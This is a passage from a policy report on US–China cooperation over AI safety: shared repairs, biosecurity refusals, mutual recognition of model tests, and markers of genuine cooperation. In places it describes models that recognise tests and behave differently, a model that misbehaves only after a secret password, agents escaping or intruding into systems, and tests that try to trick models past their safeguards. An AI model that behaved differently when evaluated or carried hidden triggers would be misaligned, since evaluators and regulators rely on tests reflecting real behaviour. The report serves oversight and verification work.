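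Sharing repairs avoids most of this difficulty. If American engineers fix a flaw in open-source software, Chinese hospitals can install the new version without using the model that found the flaw. The former American officials in Kimmel's survey were relatively hopeful about this topic. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so hospitals that are slow to install it are in more danger until they do. The two governments could agree to warn operators of vital systems shortly before a repair becomes public. Their intelligence services would probably object, because they would lose some flaws they had hoped to use.

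### Refusing help with biological weapons

Of the four kinds of joint work, preventing biological terrorism comes closest to addressing a purely common danger. An epidemic would cross borders, and a country that stops its models from helping terrorists gives its rival no military advantage. When Kimmel combined his experts' scores for feasibility and value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI models, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors.

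A full set of test questions about making a pathogen more dangerous would itself be useful to a weapons programme, so experts could compare which categories of request a model should refuse, and how they measure whether it does, without sharing the most dangerous questions and answers. They could also cooperate on safeguards outside AI. Companies in both countries make synthetic DNA to order, and a shared standard for checking customers and sequences would obstruct a terrorist whichever model he had used.

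Open-weight models are the main obstacle to threat reduction. Users who download a model can remove its refusals, and MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of such models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint research. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to stop publishing weights as an attempt to hold back its companies. That is a fair prediction, but the governments should at least discuss what test result would persuade a developer to delay publication. If a Chinese or American open-weight model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, research into better safeguards could not remove the copies already in circulation.

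### Sharing safety methods

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling models. It argues that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that a country that keeps a good technique to itself raises the risk that someone else will build a model nobody can control. Some American research might be worth publishing even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese developers could build it into open-weight models used worldwide.

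The claim about competitive advantage is too strong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developers train it to produce the kind they prefer, came partly out of safety research. It then helped to turn text predictors into commercial chatbots. Methods that make an agent obey instructions reliably would be just as welcome to a general as to a hospital manager. Publication makes sense for a country when

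(fall in the chance of a rival's accident) × (harm the accident would do at home) > (loss from a stronger rival)

If a method cut the chance of a serious accident from 3 to 2 per cent, and the accident would do 1,000 units of harm, publishing it would be worth losing up to 10 units of advantage. Ways to detect that a model is deceiving its developers, or to stop an agent from leaving a test environment, should easily meet this test, but general improvements in reliability might not. A developer could also use a safer method to justify deploying a more dangerous model, and the chance of an accident might then hardly fall.

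Accounts of failures are easier to share than methods. Helen Toner, who directs CSET, suggests that Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they have observed and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress proposes giving China a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, with time for questions. The briefing would reveal little new information, because OpenAI has already published a technical report on the attack. Chinese engineers could learn which safeguards failed, before their own agents escape.

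## When could one state rely on another's tests of an AI model?

Engineers from two countries can compare safety methods and still test every model for themselves. Mutual recognition would go further. If a Chinese institute found that a model refused to help with biological weapons, American officials would accept the finding and skip their own test.

Governments already rely on each other's tests for many traded goods, and their rules need not be identical. A European laboratory can test a radio against American rules before the maker ships it, or each government can accept inspections done under the other's rules as good enough. Either way, the importing country has to trust the testing body to be competent, honest and independent of the manufacturer.

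Diplomats also use "recognition" to mean acknowledging that a rival has legitimate security interests. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement to that effect in 1972, but it did not oblige either country to accept the other's test results. Conversely, American and Chinese aviation regulators agreed in 2017 on procedures for using each other's approvals of aircraft and parts, although their governments remained strategic rivals.

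### Radios, medicines and the Boeing 737 MAX

The European Union and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six sectors. It worked for telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference and pleasure boats. It failed for electrical safety because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories through its own programme. The EU later suspended that part. The part on medical devices never came into operation.

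The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 21 years to recognise European countries' inspections of medicine factories. It first had three years to judge whether European inspectors were as good as its own, but that period ended in 2001 without a working arrangement. The two sides tried again in 2014, and FDA staff watched European auditors assess each country's inspectorate. The FDA recognised the first eight countries in 2017 and the last in 2019.

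The sectors differed in how much judgement the work needed. A laboratory measures radio interference with an instrument, and a mistake usually does little harm, whereas a factory inspector has to judge whether hundreds of practices are together enough to produce safe medicine. Testing frontier AI is more like inspecting a factory, so an agreement that merely declared different states' tests equivalent would probably stall as the medicines part did.

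Aviation shows how recognition can go wrong after working for decades. An aircraft is certified by the regulator in the country that designs it, and other regulators usually approve it after a lighter review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, so foreign regulators were partly trusting the manufacturer. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

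China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA was among the last. Experts from nine foreign regulators, including China's, then joined an American-led review, which found that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments. The European regulator independently reviewed the design and conducted test flights. It let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA, while Chinese airlines did not resume flying passengers on it until January 2023.

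European regulators continued to rely on recognition afterwards, but they looked harder at the parts of a design that could cause a crash. They could do so because they still had their own engineers and test pilots. A government that relied on foreign tests of AI would need to keep similar skills at home, so recognition would save it less money than it might expect.

### The network of government institutes

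Ten governments have been trying to make their AI tests comparable since November 2024. Their group was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

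China is not a member. Its counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities and laboratories. China has also gone ahead with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). It is based in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* says it will help developing countries shape technical standards, among other things, but neither account mentions testing models. If the organization developed its own tests, a company could face two sets of results that nobody had compared.

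### What the joint tests found

The network's members have published three joint exercises. All three were meant to improve methods rather than to decide whether a model was safe.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, 14 languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Languages, published February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts in nine languages, plus English | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan |
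| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking exercises | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, in the pilot, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent on the mathematics problems, while the American team scored it at 96.4 per cent with the same eight worked examples in the prompts. The teams exchanged code and logs, and found that their programs extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2 per cent. If the pass mark had been 95 per cent, the model would have passed the American test but failed Singapore's first one because of a flaw in the test software.

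On the reading test, British testers recorded a score of 73.3, Singaporean testers 77.5 and American testers 82.7. The American score was highest because the Americans had spent more time finding instructions that brought out the model's best performance, not because anyone had made a mistake. An evaluator needs that best performance to judge how dangerous a model could be, so a certificate has to record how much effort the testers put into finding it.

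In the language exercise, the institutes asked models for help with crimes, privacy violations and breaches of copyright, and tried to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. A separate AI model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the AI judge and the human checker disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had rated the answer safe because of the warning.

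Differences in national law also caused problems. Some prompts tested whether a model would help someone violate copyright, and one of them involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was not improper there. Two governments with different copyright laws can still recognise each other's tests, but they would have to report such items separately instead of adding them into one score.

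In the hardest exercise, agents had to refuse harmful tasks, ignore malicious instructions hidden in files, and complete innocent tasks without leaking private data. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. Depending on the language, one of the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent.

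With 156 tasks per language and a single run, even careful scoring leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the tasks are a random sample of the situations that matter, the margin of error around a pass rate of 46 per cent is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks.

Some tests were broken. In one hacking exercise, 4 of 10 attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist. Technical faults appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failures on that set of exercises and 40 per cent of the other's. Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves about which model got worse when they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Friendly institutes can clear up ordinary errors like these by email, but a rival government that found them in a certificate might suspect they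 were deliberate.

### From shared words to accepted certificates

The exercises suggest a sequence in which each step requires more trust in the other side's work.

| Step | What the two sides do | What each must trust | Progress in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Define terms such as "refusal" and "agent" | Nothing yet | Broad agreement on principles |
| Common protocol | Agree on tasks, settings and scoring | That the other describes its methods honestly | Guidance for the simplest tests |
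| Parallel tests | Test the same model separately and compare | Very little, since each has its own result | Done in the pilot |
| Joint tests | Divide the work and share one result | The partner's share of the work | Done for languages and agents |
| Accepted certificate | One side tests and the other relies on the result | The testing body and its access to the model | None from these exercises |

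The guidance on protocols is recent and narrow. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first document on best practice, tells evaluators always to score answers by the same criteria, but allows them to prompt models differently to find out what each can do at its best. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Those are most of the tests that matter for frontier AI. The network plans to work on agents next.

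Taking part in a joint test also doesn't show that an institute could do the test alone. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found from the published record of three joint exercises that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada doing so either, so national income is not the whole explanation. Either country may have done work that wasn't recorded, or may have chosen its role. Still, an institute that has only scored another's output would struggle to check a certificate in the way the European regulator checked the 737 MAX's.

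The United States helped to lead the pilot but is not among the participants listed for the two later exercises. It remains active in the network, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says its AI centre will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". The United States has got no further with China than a plan to exchange testing practices, which would belong to the first two steps.

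### Is the tested model the deployed one?

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell customers a less cautious one. If the weights are public, anyone can compare hashes of the tested and released files. For a private model, the testing institute could record the hash during the test, and attestation by the chips might later show that the data centre was running the same file.

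Systems with identical weights can behave differently because developers add filters, hidden instructions and tools, and some store the weights less precisely to save money. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use whole applications, not bare models. A certificate would therefore have to describe the filters and tools as well as the weights.

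Even friendly evaluators can leave it unclear which model they tested. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large as one of their two models and say both have 20 to 30 billion weights, but Mistral Large 2, which anyone could download in 2024, had 123 billion. This may be a mistake, but a foreign regulator could not tell from the text which model had passed.

Evaluators can also check the deployed model through ordinary customer accounts. Suppose the approved model refused 99 per cent of a certain kind of harmful request. Evaluators could send 200 such requests and raise an alarm if the model complies with five or more. They would raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time if customers are getting the approved model, and would detect a substitute that refuses only 95 per cent of these requests about 97 per cent of the time. This would not reveal a model that misbehaves only after receiving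 a secret password, and the company would have to agree not to block the accounts.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars had it. European countries recognised one another's approvals of new cars, so a pass Volkswagen obtained by fraud in one country was valid in all of them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

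An AI model can recognise a test even when nobody planned for it to do so. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that was told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. It did so, and remarked that the exercise simulated a real application. In English alone, they found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. They attribute much of this, but not all, to unrealistic tools.

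An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the result in either direction. An agent that thinks nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. Another may behave well because it expects to be graded. The models in these exercises were weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones will probably be better at spotting a fake website. Accepting other states' results makes the problem worse, because a flaw in one institute's test environment would mislead every government that relied on it. Governments should therefore keep some of their own test scenarios private even after they begin accepting each other's results.

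### Updates and secret questions

The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to a 1967 design, which focused the review on what was new and made it easier to miss how the new software affected the whole aircraft. AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do, so a certificate that lapsed with every small change would be useless within weeks. If it never lapsed, it would soon describe a different product.

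A workable rule would tie the certificate to exact weights, tools and safeguards, and sort changes by size. A new filter might need an hour of automated tests. Further training, access to new tools or much more reasoning time would need a full retest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute recommends something similar for evaluators with little money, who should start with light tests and go deeper only where they see a warning sign. The two governments would have to agree on the categories beforehand, because developers will be tempted to call a change small.

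Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing test questions about weapons or cyberattacks would help attackers and let developers train a model to pass. The Canadian institute therefore favours openness about purpose and methods but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of how evaluators broke a model's safeguards. In February 2026, the network's members listed what to share as an unresolved question.

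When a government keeps its test questions secret, other governments find its results nearly impossible to check directly. But governments could compare their secret tests without exchanging them. Each would run its own biology test on the same five open-weight models and publish only the scores. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, each government would have some reason to think the other was measuring a similar danger. If a model passed one test but badly failed the other, the governments' experts could start by investigating that disagreement. Laboratories that test blood or drinking water check one another in much the same way, using identical samples. The comparison would work less well for frontier models, which may have dangerous abilities that the five open-weight models lack.

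### Which results could come first

Results for open-weight models are the obvious place to begin, because a government that doubts a result can download the same weights and repeat the test. An arrangement limited to these models would cover most Chinese models but few of the leading American ones, so China might fairly complain that it was getting less from it.

Language tests are another good candidate. Chinese evaluators are better placed to judge whether a model refuses a veiled request in Mandarin, and American evaluators are better placed to judge the same in English. Each side could repeat a small random sample of the other's tests with its own native speakers. In the language exercise, one annotator failed an answer because it repeated a password, while another passed the same behaviour. The two governments should therefore expect some disagreement and decide in advance how much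 they will tolerate.

When a state tests its own companies' models, other states have more reason to believe a bad result than a good one. A government institute has an obvious motive to pass a model from its country's leading company, but much less reason to claim falsely that the model helps people make weapons. If a Chinese institute reported that a Chinese model did this, American officials could start warning cloud companies while they checked the result. If it reported that the model was safe, the officials would want to know who had paid for the test, what access the testers had and whether the testers were free to publish a failure.

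A certificate that a private frontier model is safe to release should be the last kind of test result that states accept from one another. The model and the test questions are both secret, and the certifying state has a strong interest in the model passing. Even the network's members do not yet accept such certificates from one another. For now, the United States and China could treat a pass from the other as a reason to test a model less thoroughly, but not as a reason to skip testing.

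## Which observable signs would show a real shift?

If American regulators accepted a Chinese safety test in place of their own, it would be strong evidence that the two countries had begun to cooperate on AI. Nothing like that has happened. The public evidence of cooperation from 2026 is mostly three meetings between the two presidents and the friendly statements that followed.

In this section, a "real shift" means that both governments have decided to let each other check some of their frontier AI work, and will keep doing so when it becomes inconvenient. Outsiders cannot observe this decision directly, so they can only look for markers, which are events that are much more likely if the governments have made the decision than if they have merely declared it.

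### What makes a marker informative

Intelligence analysts face the same problem when judging a foreign government's intentions. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, based on advice he first wrote for CIA colleagues, Heuer (1999) advises analysts to list every plausible explanation, then take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how likely it would be under each. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. In an invented exercise about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing, Heuer gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, because Saddam could have said the same thing whatever he planned.

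Heuer also suggests recording how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence, and who would have a reason to. Analysts should not rule out deception just because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave none.

Above all, a useful sign rarely occurs without real cooperation. This is more likely if the sign requires the government to give something up, is hard to fake, and is public or at least open to checking by the other side. But a large sacrifice reveals little if an uncooperative government would also be willing to make it.

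Political scientists study such gestures as costly signals. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts them by when the sender pays and whether the price depends on what it does later. CSET applied the same four kinds to AI:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building facilities to test AI |
| Instalment | Over time, whatever it does later | Sustained verification, or accounting for chips in data centres |
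| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

Instalment costs are useful for judging an AI agreement because the other side can see whether the payments continue. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's territory, which he estimates costs about $260 million a year to maintain. A government can stop paying, so he notes that some of these commitments also need a penalty for stopping. A verification centre that two governments built together might be a reducible cost, since they would get little for their money unless an agreement followed.

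In Quek's experiments, signals of the first three kinds were more credible than free ones only when their cost was high. Signals with reducible costs were more credible even when the cost was low. The experiments measured what people believed about the sender, not whether the sender was sincere, so they are better evidence of what might persuade Beijing or Washington than of what should persuade them.

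### How far one event should change a belief

Let *b* be an observer's belief that a shift is real, *t* the chance of seeing some event if it is real, and *f* the chance of seeing the event if it is not. After the event, the belief should be

(b × t) ÷ [b × t + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose the observer starts at 10 per cent. A friendly summit statement on AI occurs 80 per cent of the time with a real shift and 40 per cent without one. The belief becomes

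(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 18 per cent

Now suppose that inspectors from each country visit a data centre in the other, which occurs 50 per cent of the time with a real shift and 2 per cent without one:

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.05 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 74 per cent

| Event | If the shift is real | If it is not | Belief if the event occurs | Belief if it does not |
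|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit statement | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Reciprocal site access | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |

Site access is a much better sign of a real shift than a friendly summit statement, even though a real shift is less likely to produce it. Summit statements are most informative when they are missing, because governments that were really cooperating would nearly always say something friendly. As the last column shows, the lack of a friendly statement at a summit would be slightly stronger evidence against a real shift than a lack of site access.

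All these probabilities are invented, and the second result depends heavily on the 2 per cent. If governments with no intention of cooperating would stage such visits 10 per cent of the time, site access would raise the belief only to 36 per cent. The starting belief is also a judgement. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Two governments could still accept some checks without a treaty.

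Observers should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Three independent summit statements would raise the belief that a real shift has occurred from 10 to 47 per cent. But the statements from Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen came from the same two leaders, who had the same reasons to sound friendly each time, so the second and third add much less than the first.

### Two cooperative gestures from the Cold War

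The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but by 1988 the US Senate had still not approved it. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the treaty's limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. Many seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the size of Soviet tests, because the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada.

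In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans put a cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb and worked out the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

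In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol to the treaty. It gave each side the right to make measurements at the other's test site when a planned explosion would exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it came into force in December.

The experiment was expensive and public, and each government let rival scientists into a place it had guarded for decades. It also produced information central to the Senate's doubts. But relations were already improving. Washington and Moscow had signed the INF Treaty, which provided for resident inspectors, in December 1987, so an observer in 1988 should have started with an estimate well above 10 per cent. The two governments also designed the experiment as a step towards ratification, which makes the sequence less surprising.

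The Apollo–Soyuz mission of July 1975 had several of the same properties. American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and their crews shook hands on television. Engineers from the two countries had spent three years designing compatible equipment and visited each other's space centres. The mission was costly, and nobody could have faked it. Yet relations got worse. The Soviet Union began deploying a new generation of missiles against Western Europe, then invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter responded by asking the Senate to delay its vote on a treaty limiting long-range missiles. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

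Apollo–Soyuz was a poor sign of a real shift because a government that planned to keep building missiles lost nothing by taking part and gained a good deal of prestige. It was also out of date by the time it flew. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had agreed on the mission three years earlier, in 1972, when relations were improving. An AI project that takes three years to arrange could mislead in the same way.

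Two cases are too few to estimate *f* reliably, but they suggest what to look for. A joint project that uses AI to find new medicines would resemble Apollo–Soyuz, because it would be worthwhile for both countries even if they never inspected each other. A joint attempt to break equipment for monitoring data centres would be closer to the 1988 experiment.

### Measuring how much verification a treaty contains

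The text of a signed agreement between two governments shows how much they have promised to let each other see. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring 31 arms control agreements in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database from 0 to 100 for "verification intensity". The score combines the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, their independence from the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. The first two factors have the most weight.

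| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Lapsed in 2026 without a replacement |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | Collapsed in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.5 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | Still in force |
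| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | Still in force |
| Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons under the sea | 13.8 | Still in force |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions. Washington and Moscow negotiated strict inspections because each wanted them and was strong enough to insist.

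The scores are rough. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves during a two-day research event, although their online tool lets users change them. The Antarctic Treaty also looks badly undervalued. It lets observers enter any station at any time, yet scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The score seems to depend more on the number of provisions than on what inspectors can do.

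A high score also does not mean that an agreement will last. In the table, the agreements with the strongest verification have ended or lost their main parties, while the weakly verified ones survive. This is probably because states demand strict checks on weapons they badly want, and are most tempted to leave agreements that limit those weapons. They have less reason to leave an agreement that bans something few of them want, such as missiles on the seabed. If the two governments signed an intrusive AI agreement, that would be good evidence of a shift, but observers would have to keep watching whether it lasted.

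Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to begin with reporting duties and inspections that follow a specific trigger, because deep access to models or training data would be hard to get. If they are right, a real but modest shift would first appear in the weaker markers, and a lack of site access in the first year would mean less than the calculation above implies.

### Ten markers

Observers should decide what will count as a shift before an event occurs, or they may rationalise whatever happens. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) set thresholds for American chip sales while many of the terms were still secret. They judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, but that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies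 on course to build frontier-scale data centres. They noted that the public would see some of the evidence, but only Congress and officials would see the rest.

The table applies the same idea to the United States and China. It runs roughly from the weakest marker to the strongest.

| Marker | What would be seen | Likeliest false alarm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text on military AI | Both governments publish the same commitment and define its terms | Vague words that each side interprets as it likes | Bessent's account only; Xi's published remark is general |
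| Reporting laws | Both countries make developers report serious incidents within days | Laws passed for purely domestic reasons | Incomplete in both; an American federal bill is under revision |
| Staffed channel | Named offices exchange routine messages every month for a year | A working line that nobody uses | Agreed in September, with no public staffing or threshold |
| Accepted tests | A regulator skips a test because the other country has done it | An exchange of test methods | An American plan to exchange methods |
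| Embarrassing disclosure | A government reports its own side's failure before the victim notices | A confession hours before a newspaper publishes the story | None known between the two governments |
| Joint verification trial | Both pay, both try to break the equipment, and they publish the failures | A conference, or a demonstration that nobody attacks | None announced |
| Exchanged chip inventories | Both confirm the exchange, and spot checks match the lists | Lists of sites that satellites had already found | None announced |
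| Agreed response to breaches | Written penalties that apply without a fresh political decision | A promise to hold consultations | None announced |
| Reciprocal access | Inspectors return several times to named data centres in both countries | One guided tour of a showpiece | None announced |
| Survival of a crisis | Messages and visits continue through a dispute of the kind that used to stop them | A dispute too mild to be a test | Not yet shown |

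Six of these markers come from proposals in earlier sections. Triolo and Al-Sayed want reporting laws, and Karson and Koh want a staffed channel. Baker and colleagues call for verification trials, as do Cankaya and colleagues. Scher and colleagues include inspections and declarations of hardware in their draft treaty, and Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what follows a breach. They mostly proposed these as policies, not as tests of sincerity. The other four markers are this report's own, as are the ranking, the false alarms and the details of what would count.

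The staffed channel shows why those details matter. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in September. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what the leaders settled. A year of routine monthly messages would be stronger evidence, because each government would have to keep paying competent people to write and answer them. In Quek's terms, the announcement ties the governments' hands slightly, and the staff are an instalment cost.

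One sign of a real shift would be a government promptly telling a rival about an embarrassing incident that the rival had not noticed. For example, Washington might tell Beijing within a day or two that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems. A government that expected its rival to exploit the news would normally keep quiet until it was forced to disclose. OpenAI's warning to Australia about the Medicare intrusion would only partly qualify. Australia had not noticed the intrusion, but the warning came weeks late and went from a company to an ally.

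An exchange of chip inventories would give the American and Chinese governments stronger evidence of a shift than it would give anyone else, because they would probably keep the lists secret. The public would know only that the exchange had happened. American legislators might see more, and their reactions could be a useful clue, especially if a known sceptic of arms control read the Chinese list and still supported the arrangement.

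A government that wanted to look cooperative could use a published list like this to pick the easiest steps. Observers should give little credit for several weak markers in a row. They should also be suspicious if a government does the visible part of a marker but avoids the part that opens it to scrutiny, for instance by paying for a joint trial but refusing to let the other side attack the equipment.

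### Applying the test to recent events

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi greeting Trump at the airport with a hug for the November summit in Shenzhen, a break with nearly five decades of Chinese practice. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the newspaper that China needed to stop a spiral of American export controls. A Chinese government that wanted only to slow those controls would have arranged the same welcome, so it is almost useless as evidence about AI inspections.

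Military contacts are slightly more informative. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. It was their first such meeting since their governments promised in September to finish a memorandum on the subject. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. A government that only wanted to avoid an accidental war would also have attended, so the meeting is stronger evidence of caution than of willingness to accept checks.

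Earlier channels between the United States and China provide a standard for the last marker in the table. In 2022, Beijing cancelled maritime talks and suspended a military hotline over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they made only limited use of it afterwards. The AI channel would outperform earlier channels if it kept working through a comparable dispute over Taiwan.

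A milder test came in early December. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* relays a New York Times report, citing American officials, that the hackers had used an AI tool called Artex. A Chinese engineer had released it in the summer to help organisations defend themselves, and attackers then adapted it. The evidence against Beijing is incomplete. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that a November FBI alert about Artex did not mention these breaches or blame China for them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusation.

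Trump played the matter down, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us." His calm is weak evidence that cooperation survived a crisis, because other explanations fit at least as well. He may regard espionage as normal, or he may want to avoid a quarrel just before he meets Xi at the G20 summit in Miami. Spying is also a poor test of the incident channel, because no government wants to answer questions about it.

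Beijing may not know who used Artex, because it is open to anyone and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. If Washington sent a question through the channel and Beijing replied with server records that American investigators could check, that would be much stronger evidence of a real shift than a denial or a claim not to know. Neither government had announced any such exchange by early December. The speed of the reply would also matter, since the FBI warned that some intruders using Artex had gained privileged access to a network in under three hours.

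Some American measures are easy to check but provide little evidence about China. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the accord more precise than the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after Shenzhen. But the accord is voluntary, China has no part in it, and the companies have their own reasons to stop their agents from breaking into things. The audits could eventually supply the records that a reporting law or an incident channel would need.

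### Signs of reversal

An observer who became more confident after seeing a strong marker should be ready to change course. Suppose belief stands at 74 per cent after reciprocal visits, and one government then ignores an urgent message about a runaway agent. If that happens 5 per cent of the time with a real shift and 50 per cent without one, belief falls to

(0.74 × 0.05) ÷ (0.74 × 0.05 + 0.26 × 0.5) ≈ 22 per cent

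A single unanswered call would undo most of the gain. The cause might be innocent, such as an untrained duty officer or a broken line, but a government that valued the channel would apologise and fix the fault within days.

A missed meeting is a weaker sign. It is unclear whether November's round of AI talks took place, and that uncertainty would matter more if the governments also failed to set a date for the next round by the end of the G20 summit.

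Governments can start withholding information before any formal break. Russia stopped sharing information under New START three years before the treaty lapsed. For AI, the first signs might be shorter incident notices, unanswered routine questions, or new data centres with disguised cooling equipment. A government might also do these things because it feared theft or sabotage, so the strongest sign would be a sudden refusal to provide something it had provided before. Another sign would be a sanction based on information from the channel or an inventory, which would give the other side good reason to stop sharing.

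New chip restrictions can be a poor sign of whether the US and China are moving towards or away from cooperation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, a week after restricting remote access to chips, the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies. Much of the pressure for this came from a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage at Nvidia and chip smuggling, not from the AI talks. Washington would probably have tightened the rules whether or not the two governments were preparing to cooperate.

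A permanent ban on chip sales would be more serious. Lau and colleagues report that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence law, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. A president can relax an ordinary export rule in exchange for inspections but could not offer China something that Congress had banned. The act would tie American hands, in Quek's sense, by ruling out a trade of chips for inspections, one of the more obvious bargains.

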